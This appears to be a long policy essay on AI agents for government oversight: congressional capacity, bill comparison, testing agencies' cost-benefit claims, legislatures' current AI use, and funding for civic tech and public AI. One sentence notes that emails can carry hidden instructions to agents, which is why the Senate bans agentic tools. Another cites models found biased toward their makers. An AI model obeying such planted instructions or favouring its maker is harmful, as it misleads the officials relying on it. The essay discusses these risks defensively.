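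Publishing findings can sometimes lead to a price cut or a repayment, but trials of voter information found that voters who receive bad news about politicians often do not act on it. A watchdog therefore also needs a partner that can impose consequences, and that partner will have limited time too. Ukraine's auditors, for instance, monitored only about one in 300 public purchases in a year. Such a partner can do more with 20 complete files than with 5,850 flags. Before the newspaper starts, it could ask the city auditor what evidence would be enough to open a case, and have its agents collect that evidence. If the auditor reports to the mayor whose office approved the payments, the newspaper should look for another partner.

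## Agents for legislatures

A legislature can act on a watchdog's findings and summon officials for its own inquiries, but it has far fewer people than the departments it oversees.

### Staff, data and expertise

A member of the US House of Representatives may employ at most 18 permanent staff, who answer constituents, write speeches and follow every subject the member votes on. Congress also has committee staff and shared agencies such as the Congressional Research Service, with roughly 600 employees, and the larger Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. The executive branch employs about two million civilians. Companies and other groups spent about $4.4 billion on lobbying the federal government in 2024.

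The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills, is one example of the shortage. It had 78 attorneys and 23 support staff in 2025, according to testimony cited in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). In the previous two-year Congress, the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. With 78 attorneys, that is more than one document each per working day. The office has hired quickly, but 58% of its attorneys now have less than ten years' service.

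Congress used to have its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office had about 140 permanent staff and produced some 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests. In 1995 a new Republican majority led by Speaker Newt Gingrich stopped funding it, which saved about $22 million a year. The majority also cut House committee staff by about a third. The Government Accountability Office has since built up a technology team, but *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the OTA. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it would mainly need to fund it again.

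Even with more staff, Congress would still depend on the executive for information. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) points out that agencies mostly control the production of the records Congress relies on to oversee them. A committee that doubts a cost estimate has to ask the agency for the data behind it, and then needs someone who can tell whether the data are any good.

### Reading bills and tracing amendments

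Comparing texts is the safest job to give an agent. Many bills consist of instructions to change single words in other laws, so readers need those laws to understand them. The U.S. House already has software, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change existing law and how two versions of a bill differ. An agent could also explain who gains a duty or loses a right. It needs the official, current text of every law the bill affects, and it may still overlook a new definition that changes the meaning of many other sections. Ordinary comparison software should therefore find the changes, and the language model should only explain them, so that a mistake by the model can't hide an altered word.

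Tracing an amendment to its source is harder. In 2013 a project called LobbyPlag compared amendments to the European Union's data protection law with lobbyists' papers and found copied passages. In 2019 American journalists reported that, over eight years, state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills. To trace amendments, an agent would need dated drafts and the lobbyists' own documents, many of which are private. Lobbyists can also use AI to reword their text and hide the copying. An agent could look for similar meaning instead of similar wording, but it would then also flag amendments that two people thought of independently. Requiring members to declare who supplied a text would probably reveal more than an agent could.

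### Testing an agency's claims

Agencies often justify a rule by estimating that its benefits exceed its costs, and the result can depend on a few assumptions. Suppose a rule costs $600 million now and will prevent 150 deaths in 20 years' time. If the agency values each death prevented at v and discounts future benefits at a yearly rate r, the benefit in today's money is

B = 150v / (1 + r)²⁰.

With v at $10 million and r at 3%, B is about $831 million and the rule is worthwhile. If r is 7%, B falls to $388 million and the rule costs more than it gains. Halving v while keeping r at 3% has a similar effect, reducing B to $415 million.

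Caputo wants legislators to be able to see choices such as the discount rate, and how the result would change if they chose differently. An agent with the agency's spreadsheet could rerun the calculation in seconds, but a PDF summary might not contain enough information. The agent might also invent a figure to fill a gap, so each number should link to its place in the record. No agent can settle which discount rate is right, because that depends on how much people today should sacrifice for people in 20 years.

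### Following money and constituents' cases

To follow spending, an agent has to connect the sum that Congress approved with the resulting contracts and payments. An important link is the apportionment, a document in which the White House budget office tells an agency how much it may spend and when. A 2022 law requires the budget office to publish these documents, but the office took its database of them offline in March 2025 and restored public access only in August, after losing in court. Even with full data, an agent may misread the accounts, for instance by reporting money as missing when the agency has signed a contract but not yet paid the bill.

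Members' offices also help constituents in disputes with public bodies. An agent could prepare these cases much as it would prepare the tenant's own appeal. The agent needs the constituent's written consent, because her file may contain medical or immigration details that she would not want an outside company to hold. The agent might also promise her a result that the member cannot deliver.

Pooling cases may be more useful than handling each one faster. If forty-one tenants write to ten members, each office sees about four complaints and may treat them as bad luck. The House's Case Compass project lets offices combine anonymised case data. An agent could search the combined data for recurring reasons for refusal, if the offices label cases consistently.

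### Overseeing automated decisions

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo. A committee that examined one high-impact system a week would take more than eight years to get through them all. An agent could sort the inventory by risk, but it would need to see a system's decisions to judge whether they are good.

Suppose a system decides 100,000 benefit claims and investigators recheck 400 chosen at random. If they find 20 mistakes, the error rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points, which is precise enough to judge the system overall. But if 2% of claimants have a rare disability, the sample will include only about eight of them, and the system could be failing most of that group without anyone noticing. The investigators should therefore draw extra cases from small groups. An agent could help with the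 rechecking, but if it uses the same model as the agency, it may repeat the agency's mistakes.

Australian senators understood the problem with the government's "Robodebt" scheme without AI, but could not make the government stop. From 2016, the scheme spread benefit recipients' yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly claimed benefits. The government demanded repayment from more than 400,000 people. A Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme in 2017, but the government kept using averaged income until a court case in 2019, and later refused to give senators its legal advice.

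### How legislatures use AI now

AI use in the US House has spread faster than the means of checking the results. The House barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 because of the risk of leaks, but in September 2025 its leaders announced that thousands of staff would get a version of it. Staff use ChatGPT and similar tools to write memos, summarise bills, prepare for hearings and answer constituents, according to a CNBC analysis summarised in *ChatGPT найчастіше використовують американські конгресмени* (Сизов, 2026).

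Staff and outside groups also draft bills with AI. Stan reports that one person who has advised the Office of Legislative Counsel told Politico that its lawyers spend longer repairing these drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. This is one anonymous adviser's impression, though Politico spoke to eight current and former officials. It is plausible because a lawyer who receives a fluent draft has to check every cross-reference without the writer's knowledge of why each one is there. Courts have the same problem with AI-written briefs.

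The Senate is stricter. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices have chatbots but may not use the more advanced systems they are debating how to regulate. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) lists three approved chat tools, from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and says the Senate bars tools that can access its drives or email on their own. The caution is reasonable, since any constituent can send an email with hidden instructions for an agent. But an agent that reads only public bills and agency records, on a computer with no link to the Senate's email, would avoid most of that risk.

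Since 2018, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has developed Ulysses, a set of tools that label bills by subject, find similar earlier proposals and group citizens' comments on bills. By 2025 the Chamber was adding language models. In a 2022 study, Albuquerque and colleagues trained software to find the names of people, laws and organisations in the Chamber's documents. It scored about 81% on a measure that penalises both missed names and false ones. That is good enough for a search engine, but an agent that missed one law in five could not be trusted to identify which laws a bill repeals. Newer models would probably do better.

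Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented three tools in 2025, all developed with university researchers. Norma helps staff research legislation, MSE helps deputies draft amendments, and DepuChat answers the public's questions about what deputies do. Deputies and citizens will need different evidence that these tools work, because a badly drafted amendment wastes a few hours of a lawyer's time, while a wrong answer about how a deputy voted could mislead voters.

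In guidelines published in December 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to begin with small, low-risk AI projects, keep people responsible for decisions and monitor systems after introducing them. The POPVOX Foundation, an American non-profit that helps legislatures adopt technology, gives staff similar practical advice and works on constituents' cases. Its head, Marci Harris, told Politico that a discussion of Congress's ability to legislate is really about the Office of Legislative Counsel. If she is right, a tool that helps the office's lawyers check drafts would help the House more than another tool that writes them. A trial could give similar drafts to lawyers with and without the tool, then compare the hours spent and the errors left.

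### Would AI let lawmakers write more detailed laws?

Legislators often pass a law in general terms and leave the details to an agency, partly because they lack the time and expertise to settle them. Schneier and Sanders expect AI to reduce this dependence, because lawmakers already want more complex laws. In 2024, the Supreme Court gave American lawmakers a stronger reason to write detailed laws. It ruled in Loper Bright that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a court may now decide what Congress leaves vague.

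A rent-support law, for example, could require "reasonable proof of income" and let the housing office decide what counts. A more detailed law could list the acceptable documents, set a deadline for the office to decide appeals, and require payment if the office misses it. Tenants would be much better off under the more detailed law. An agent could help a legislator's small staff find gaps in the list or conflicts with other laws.

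Detailed laws are less attractive when the facts keep changing. If Congress writes a pollution limit into a law, it has to pass another law to change the limit when scientists learn more. It would do better to decide the questions it has strong views on, such as how much risk is acceptable, and let the agency calculate the limit. Schneier and Sanders also expect AI to help civil servants enforce rules that companies are used to avoiding, so the executive may gain power through enforcement while losing some of its power to set rules.

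### Caputo's "scrutable" state and Broughel's objection

In a proposal he first made in February 2026 and has since revised, Caputo argues that modern government needs expert agencies to handle complex problems, but Congress, courts and the public cannot easily understand what the experts decide. They check whether agencies followed procedure instead, and the procedures accumulate until they are hard to understand too. His example is a recent change to one number in an air-quality standard, which took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

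He hopes that AI can make government more "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can more easily understand its actions and attribute them to a responsible official. Congressional staff could ask an AI system questions in ordinary language about the whole record of a major rule. The system could also warn a legislator when a new rule stretches a term in an old law, years before a lawsuit would. GAO, the Congressional Research Service or a revived OTA could run it.

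For agencies' own AI, Caputo proposes three legal changes:

- A "Model and System Dossier" would record a system's purpose, data, test results for different groups, changes and responsible officials, along with any limits the supplier places on disclosure.
- An update that significantly changes who gets a benefit, or why, would count as a change to the rule and need the same public process.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, instead of deferring to their expertise.

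*A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) replies to a shorter essay by Caputo, objecting that it describes what agencies could produce with AI but leaves out what officials want. An agency may decide for one reason and publish another. If so, better tools would give it more convincing justifications for the same decisions. Broughel, an economist, adds that AI could make agencies less well informed. If AI makes expert comments on a rule easy to write, they could lose their value as a signal, as protest marches did when they became easy to organise. Officials may then discount all comments, and people with real knowledge will stop writing them. Broughel wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes.

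In a note published with Broughel's article, Caputo accepts that agencies might stage "scrutability theater" and carry on as before. He also agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary, but he thinks advanced AI might itself improve agencies' incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine decisions directly.

Caputo's reply is convincing where overseers can compare an agency's claim with evidence from elsewhere. If a housing ministry predicts that a new form will halve the number of wrongful refusals, tribunal results and a random sample of cases will show whether it did. An agency that expected such a check would have a reason to predict honestly. But if the ministry states that it considered three alternatives, an agent can confirm only that the record describes them. Robodebt supports Broughel, since the senators' understanding of the scheme did not change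 the government's incentives. Caputo himself writes that AI cannot make unwilling legislators oversee agencies.

The two positions suggest that Congress could require agencies to publish a measurable prediction with each major rule. GAO would test the prediction after a fixed period, using data that GAO had collected or verified itself. If the prediction failed badly, the rule would lapse unless the agency justified it again. Agencies might make predictions so cautious that they would almost certainly come true, so GAO should also compare each prediction with the benefits the agency claimed when it argued for the rule.

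### What a legislature should control

To be independent, a legislature needs a choice of models and its own way of testing them, particularly when it is writing laws about the companies that supply them. It does not have to train its own model. CNBC found that House offices spent about $100,580 on ChatGPT and $13,160 on Claude in the year to March 2026, not counting free accounts and AI included in larger software contracts. Stan (2026) notes in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* that the House has thus chosen a main supplier before writing rules for the industry.

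The sums are trivial for OpenAI. The greater concern is that staff may ask a company's model to assess a bill about that company. Finke and Casper found several models biased in their makers' favour. The company might also run the servers that hold the draft. For such bills, staff could use an open-weight model on the legislature's own computers and compare its answers with those of competing suppliers' models. The legislature should keep a private set of test questions, based on past bills with errors its lawyers already know about, and rerun it whenever a supplier updates a model.

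The law has to give the agent access to the executive's data and set a consequence for refusal. Otherwise the agent will work only as long as the executive chooses to cooperate. A legislature should also keep dated copies of everything it receives, so that an agency cannot quietly replace a spreadsheet or take a database offline. The legislature needs the right to run test cases on an agency's automated systems and to see any contract that stops the agency from answering questions about them.

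The governing party may have little interest in using these rights against its own government. In October 2026 the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed briefing about President Trump's use of AI, including for military operations. They wanted to know about security, record retention and supplier contracts (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The president's chatbot conversations may count as presidential records that he has to preserve (Dille, 2026, *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*). But minority members generally cannot issue a subpoena without the majority's support, so they can do little if the White House declines to provide the records.

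If committee chairs also controlled the agents, the minority could no longer analyse even what was already available. Every member should therefore have the same tools and the same access to the legislature's archive. Party leaders should not be able to read the logs, since a member's questions to an agent could reveal which bill she plans to oppose. A board like the OTA's, divided equally between the parties, could oversee the system and decide who may inspect it.

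Lobbyists will have the same models and more money to spend on them. In a 2023 essay, Schneier and Sanders described how AI could help lobbyists find "microlegislation", small changes in wording that benefit a narrow interest and few people notice. More detailed laws would give lobbyists more places to hide such changes. Opponents of a bill can also try to overwhelm a legislature with amendments. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used a computer program to produce about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. Reading them without a break, at one minute each, would have taken more than 150 years. The Senate's president rejected the vast majority without a vote.

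That power is dangerous if the president wants to silence the opposition. A limit on amendments per member, agreed before anyone knows which bill it will affect, would be fairer. To catch microlegislation, a legislature could require the final text to be public for several days before the vote and let its own lawyers, the minority and outside watchdogs run their agents on it. Even if a lobbyist's agent spent months finding the right three words to add, these reviewers would only need to notice the addition.

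## Who pays, and what the payer can control

A legislature can pay for agents out of its own budget, but a tenants' association or a small newspaper usually needs someone else's money. The funder can withdraw the money, attach conditions or favor some kinds of work. Civic tech depended on outside money for most of two decades, and several of its main funders left even though they were pleased with the work.

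### The rise and retreat of civic tech funding

Early figures for civic tech investment made the field look richer than it was, because almost half the money went to four companies whose products had little to do with holding institutions to account. GovFresh's *Knight* (2013) reports that the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism and civic projects, counted more than $430 million of investment in 102 civic tech companies and organisations between January 2011 and May 2013. Airbnb received $118 million of that, and Nextdoor, Waze and CouchSurfing received $92 million between them.

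Omidyar Network, set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, was a more important funder of accountability tools. Its civic tech team, which later became a separate organisation called Luminate, put over $110 million into 75 organisations in 18 countries over ten years. *From Civic Tech to Civic Empowerment*, Luminate's review of that decade, reports that some services that help people apply for benefits had become financially sustainable, but few tools for political participation had found revenue to cover their costs. A few years later, Luminate decided to end its domestic work in the United States and most of Europe by the end of 2023. It praised the organisations it was leaving and acknowledged that some relied heavily on its support.

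The Sunlight Foundation built about 50 public databases on American government and politics, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Becoming an Ancestor* (2020). In 2016 its board decided that the foundation would stop building tools and maintaining databases. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website about non-profits, cites a report in The Atlantic that Sunlight had received no new multimillion-dollar grant for operating costs since 2012 and relied on its chairman's contributions. The Sunlight Foundation (2016) gave other reasons: technology had matured, so its early role as an innovator in transparency was less urgent; a Supreme Court ruling had limited what it could achieve against money in politics; and the board had not found a convincing new director. ProPublica and another non-profit took over some of the databases, and Sunlight closed in 2020.

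The largest recent loss of funding came from the US government, which in early 2025 ended more than 1,600 foreign aid awards for democracy, human rights, governance and peacebuilding, worth over $14 billion. That was almost 70% of its awards in the field, according to Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025), which used incomplete official data. Nearly half the organisations it surveyed had received at least 50% of their budgets from the US government. IFES's *Surveying the Global Democracy Sector* (2025) surveyed 125 organisations and found that 84% had lost funding because of aid cuts. Most had found some new support, but only 5% said it made up for most of the loss.

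### Why launches attracted the money

Grants tended to pay for new tools without securing money for their upkeep. Making All Voices Count, a programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, supported technology for making governments more accountable. The British, American and Swedish governments, Open Society Foundations and Omidyar Network funded it, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Making All Voices Count*. The Communication Initiative's *Supporting Innovation and the Use of Technologies in Accountability Initiatives* reports that the programme funded 72 innovation projects but only 38 to expand existing work.

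The International Republican Institute's *Sustaining and Scaling Civic and Government Technology* draws on interviews with 53 people, mostly outside North America. In 47 of the interviews, people complained about what funders would pay for and how. Funders preferred new projects to existing ones and often provided funding for a year or less, so teams skipped user testing or never measured their results. One practitioner described having to define a problem, build a tool, improve it and evaluate it with only enough money to understand the problem.

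Suppose a complaint tool costs $100,000 to build and $40,000 a year to run. A one-year grant of $140,000 lets the funder announce a launch. Another four years would cost $160,000, more than the tool cost to build, without giving the funder anything new to announce. An AI agent probably needs more upkeep than a website, because it can stop working whenever the housing office changes a form or the developer replaces the model.

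Knight Foundation's *Scaling Civic Tech* separates "builder" capital, which pays for starting and expanding an organisation, from "buyer" revenue, which pays for its regular work. The civic tech companies that grew most had found a buyer, usually a government. NextRequest, for instance, sells software that helps officials process public records requests. The public benefits too, but officials pay for it because it saves them time. They would have little reason to buy an agent that finds their mistakes.

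### What an agent would cost

Suppose a non-profit service handles five cases a year for each of one million users. In a typical case, its agent takes 30 steps. At each step it reads 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of rules, letters and notes, and over the whole case it writes 100,000 tokens, including its reasoning. Model prices vary widely and change often. This estimate uses $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, Anthropic's price for its mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. The computing for one case then costs

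1.5 × $3 + 0.1 × $15 = $6.

The other figures in the table are assumptions too.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $6 for each of 5 million cases | $30 million |
| Human review | Half an hour at $40 an hour, for one case in five | $20 million |
| Legal help | Five hours at $100 an hour, for one case in 50 | $50 million |
| Software, security and user support | A fixed team | $10 million |
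| Total | $22 per case, or $110 per user | $110 million |

Legal help is the largest item, although 98% of cases never reach a lawyer. If computing cost a tenth as much, the total would fall by only a quarter, to $83 million. If twice as many cases needed a lawyer, the total would rise to $160 million. If computing cost more than $10 a case, it would become the largest item, and above $14 it would cost more than the reviewers and lawyers together. Computing costs could rise that high in disputes where the side that spends more on computing tends to win.

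The service costs $110 per user, which is little compared with the rent support a tenant might lose. But running the service for a year would cost about as much as Omidyar Network and Luminate spent on civic tech in a decade.

### Comparing the payers

Every source of money has someone who can stop it and favours some kinds of case.

| Source | Who can stop the money | What it rewards | Who misses out |
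|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grants | The foundation's board | New projects that fit its current strategy | Groups with no one to write applications |
| Membership dues | The members | Results that members notice | People who can't pay, or don't know they have a grievance |
| User fees | Each user | Keeping people subscribed | People with no spare money |
| Share of winnings | The company, when cases stop paying | Large cash claims that settle quickly | People who want a repair or an explanation |
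| Government budgets | Ministers and legislators | Low costs and little embarrassment | Anyone whose cases the government excludes |
| Levies on industry | The legislature or regulator | Work within a legal mandate | People in dispute with a body that pays no levy |
| Gifts and credits from AI companies | The company | Use of its products, and good publicity | People with a complaint against the company |

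A user fee of about $9 a month would cover the whole estimated cost, and no outside funder could end the service. But a tenant behind on her rent might cancel just before she needed it. A membership organisation can charge better-off members more and help the rest for free, if it can recruit enough of them. In 1983 Illinois created the Citizens Utility Board to represent energy and telephone customers, and let it enclose membership appeals with utility bills. Three years later, in a Californian case, the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not force a utility to carry a consumer group's message, and the board lost its cheapest way of reaching people.

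If the company charges a share of winnings, the tenant pays nothing up front, but her interests and the company's can conflict. Suppose the office owes her $1,200 and offers $900, and the company takes 25% of whatever she gets. If she accepts, she keeps $675 and the company earns $225. If she has a 90% chance of winning the full amount at a hearing, she can expect $810 on average, so she should refuse the offer. But if the hearing costs the company $60 in staff time, it can expect only $210 after that expense, so it would prefer that she accept.

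Foundations can afford cases that earn nothing, but their priorities change. Omidyar Network planned to spend most of its 2025 programme budget on a new strategy for digital technology and AI, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. That could help groups building agents now, though the next change of strategy could hurt them. Open Society Foundations cut its staff from around 2,000 to 500 in a restructuring. It now intends to give longer, more flexible grants, according to Devex's *OSF’s new strategy bets on longer-term, more flexible funding*.

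### Money that politicians find hard to cut

Some public bodies have funding arrangements meant to protect them from the people they may criticise. The US Congress used to approve money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance, so that politicians could not quickly punish stations for their coverage. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had approved for the next two years, and the corporation shut down. Congress could do this because it had promised the money but not yet paid it.

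German public broadcasters have stronger protection. An independent commission works out how much they need from the household fee, and the sixteen states may depart from its figure only for narrow reasons. When Saxony-Anhalt blocked an increase in 2020, the broadcasters went to the Constitutional Court, which put the increase into effect the following year. The states then failed to adopt the next recommended increase in time for 2025, and the broadcasters sued again. A court can enforce a funding rule, but a year or two without the money would be enough to close a small charity.

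Legal aid shows that a funder can keep paying and still control the work. The Legal Services Corporation, whose board has members from both parties, distributes federal money to American legal aid groups. Since 1996 Congress has barred these groups from bringing class actions, even with money from other donors. Forty-one tenants with the same refusal letter could each get a federally funded lawyer, but those lawyers could not bring a class action for them. Congress also barred the groups from challenging welfare laws on behalf of benefit claimants, until the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2001. In England, Parliament removed most benefits cases from legal aid in 2013, and the number of people who got legal aid for these cases fell by about 99% within a few years.

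Financial firms fund Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service through a levy and a fee for each complaint beyond the first few, whoever wins. Consumers pay nothing, and a bank can avoid the fee by settling a valid complaint before it reaches the ombudsman. The ombudsman's powers are less secure than its income. In 2025, after criticism from the industry, the Treasury proposed limiting its freedom to decide what is fair.

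A similar charge could pay for agents that challenge public offices. If one in five of the five million cases ended with an institution correcting its decision, a charge of $110 per correction would raise the $110 million. The offices that made the most mistakes would pay the most. The money should go into a common fund run by someone other than the service that provides the agents, because a service that earned $110 from every mistake would have little incentive to help prevent them.

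Some consumer groups in California already get paid for results. The state's utilities commission can order an energy company to reimburse a group that made a "substantial contribution" to one of the commission's decisions. The group has to finance its work until the payment arrives, which favours established groups with savings. Payment also depends on what the commission counts as a contribution.

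### What AI companies and foundations offer now

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, offers unusually flexible grants. In December 2025, its People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, chosen from nearly 3,000 applicants, and it later added $9.5 million (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). In October 2026, the foundation announced another $50 million for 163 groups, an average of about $307,000 each (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). One of them, JustFix in New York, is exploring tools that help renters understand rent records and deal with eviction. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance in California is testing AI for taking on new clients.

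Most of these grants are unrestricted, and grantees may use any company's AI or none. But OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) required most applicants to have a yearly budget of at least $500,000, which excludes many tenants' associations. Few of the 2026 grantees had also received money in the first round, so most of the earlier groups have to pay for upkeep some other way. The foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its published terms do not forbid grantees from helping people with complaints against the company, but a charity hoping for another grant might hesitate to do so.

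Product credits give the company that donates them more influence than cash does. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest gift to the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowship programme for local newsrooms is $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits. A newsroom that builds its tools around those credits must pay the normal price or rebuild when they run out, and may depend on a company it ought to investigate. Credits also cover only computing. Anthropic offers credits and support worth $1.5 million a year to NextLadder Ventures, an American funder of tools for people on low incomes, according to TechRadar's *A new Bill Gates charity foundation is spending $1bn*. Even if all of that were credits, it would cover the computing for 250,000 cases in the estimate above but would not pay for any lawyers.

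NextLadder itself has much more money. Ballmer Group's *National Philanthropies Join Forces to Advance Economic Mobility* (2025) announced more than $1 billion for it over 15 years. Chowdhry's *NextLadder Ventures* describes a later plan to spend $1 billion in seven years, partly on tools for benefits and social services. Some of the money will be invested rather than given as grants. An investor who expects a return will probably prefer an agent that finds people new benefits to one that spends months contesting a refusal.

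Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative by ten American foundations, has concentrated on how society governs AI. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000, mostly for research, advocacy and training, and $3 million for a project on giving communities a say over AI. None of the listed grants pays for an agent that handles people's claims. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million and gave priority to projects that use open-weight or open-source models. Using such models would keep a tenants' association from depending on one AI company, but the call covers education, work and culture, so a tool for housing appeals would have difficulty qualifying.

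### Public AI

Even a charity with secure funding needs an AI model, and public AI would reduce its dependence on companies for one. Public AI means models and computing power provided for public benefit under public or non-profit control. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders argue that governments should offer such models free or at cost, as they provide schools and roads. A public developer has no shareholders to satisfy, and voters can replace the politicians responsible for it. Schneier and Sanders want public AI to exist alongside corporate AI and be good enough that companies have to match its openness and availability. They doubt that non-profits could provide this by themselves, because the cost of training a model would leave them vulnerable to corporate influence.

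Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering what agent advocates need. Many of the best open-weight models come from companies such as Meta and Google, whose licences will probably forbid agents that take revenue from their platforms, or from Chinese developers, who must follow their government's rules. Kapoor and colleagues also want affordable public computing power, because they expect capable agents to need too much computing power for people's own devices for some time.

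Switzerland has built a model of this kind. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the methods for reconstructing the training data, under a licence that allows commercial use. About 40% of the training text was not in English, and it included Swiss German and Romansh, which companies have little commercial reason to support. Apertus was already well behind the leading models at release, so a charity would have to test whether it could handle appeals reliably.

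Governments that pay for AI systems do not always control them. Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION project, which adapts models to South-East Asian languages, based a 2025 version on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that the British government has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that one of the government's tools for sorting consultation responses runs on an OpenAI model. A government in this position is a customer, and the company still decides how to train the model.

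A government may not pay for a public AI model that helps people challenge it. Schneier and Sanders accept that some people will distrust their own government's model, but argue that citizens of a democracy have more say over the state than over companies, especially companies that face little competition. That is true of voters as a whole. People who depend on rent support are a minority, though, and the cut to English legal aid shows how easily a majority can remove help it doesn't expect to need.

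How serious the objection is depends on what the state supplies. A tenants' association that downloaded Apertus would keep its copy and its files out of the Swiss government's reach, as with any open-weight model. The training could be biased, but outsiders could look for bias in the published code and data. The government could refuse to pay for a better version, and the association's copy would gradually become outdated. If the government also ran the computers, it would have much more power, because it could suspend the association's account or inspect its requests. If it employed the lawyers too, it could choose which cases they took, as Congress does.

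A country could therefore fund the training of an open model from its research budget and let independent organisations run it. A different source, such as the charge on corrected decisions, could pay for reviewers and lawyers. A minister who disliked an appeal could then not remove all the funding by cutting one budget.

### Terms for a grant

A funder that wants an agent to keep running after its launch should offer the charity at least five years of core support, to spend on salaries, security or a replacement model as it sees fit. The funder should also promise a year's notice if it does not intend to renew. The complaint tool that costs $40,000 a year to run would need $200,000 over five years, and the charity could plan for all of it from the start.

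A promise of future payments is not enough, as the American public broadcasters discovered. The funder could transfer the whole sum on the first day to an independent trustee, who would release it in quarterly installments. The grant agreement should list the only grounds for stopping payment, such as fraud or the charity's closure. It should also state that a case against the funder, or against a company it owns shares in, is not a ground for stopping payment.

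The charity needs the right to move to another model at any time. It should own its instructions, case files and test cases, in formats that other software can read. If an AI company gives credits, the agreement should let the charity exchange unused credits for cash at a fixed rate. The grant should also pay for a yearly trial in which a different model handles a sample of old cases, to check that the charity can switch in practice.

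Perhaps a fifth of the grant should depend on cases resolved, a small enough share that one bad year would not close the service. Payment per user would reward sign-ups, and U-Report gained hundreds of thousands of users without any demonstrated effect on policy. But a flat payment per resolved case would soon lead the charity to stop taking hard cases. If the funder pays $50 per case, the charity gains $40 on a misfiled payslip that costs $10 to sort out and loses $550 on a dispute over the meaning of "household" that costs $600. The funder should therefore pay more for harder kinds of case. It should also pay when the agent correctly tells someone that she has no claim. To check the figures, an outside auditor could phone 200 randomly chosen users each year and ask whether they got the money or the answer that the charity reported.
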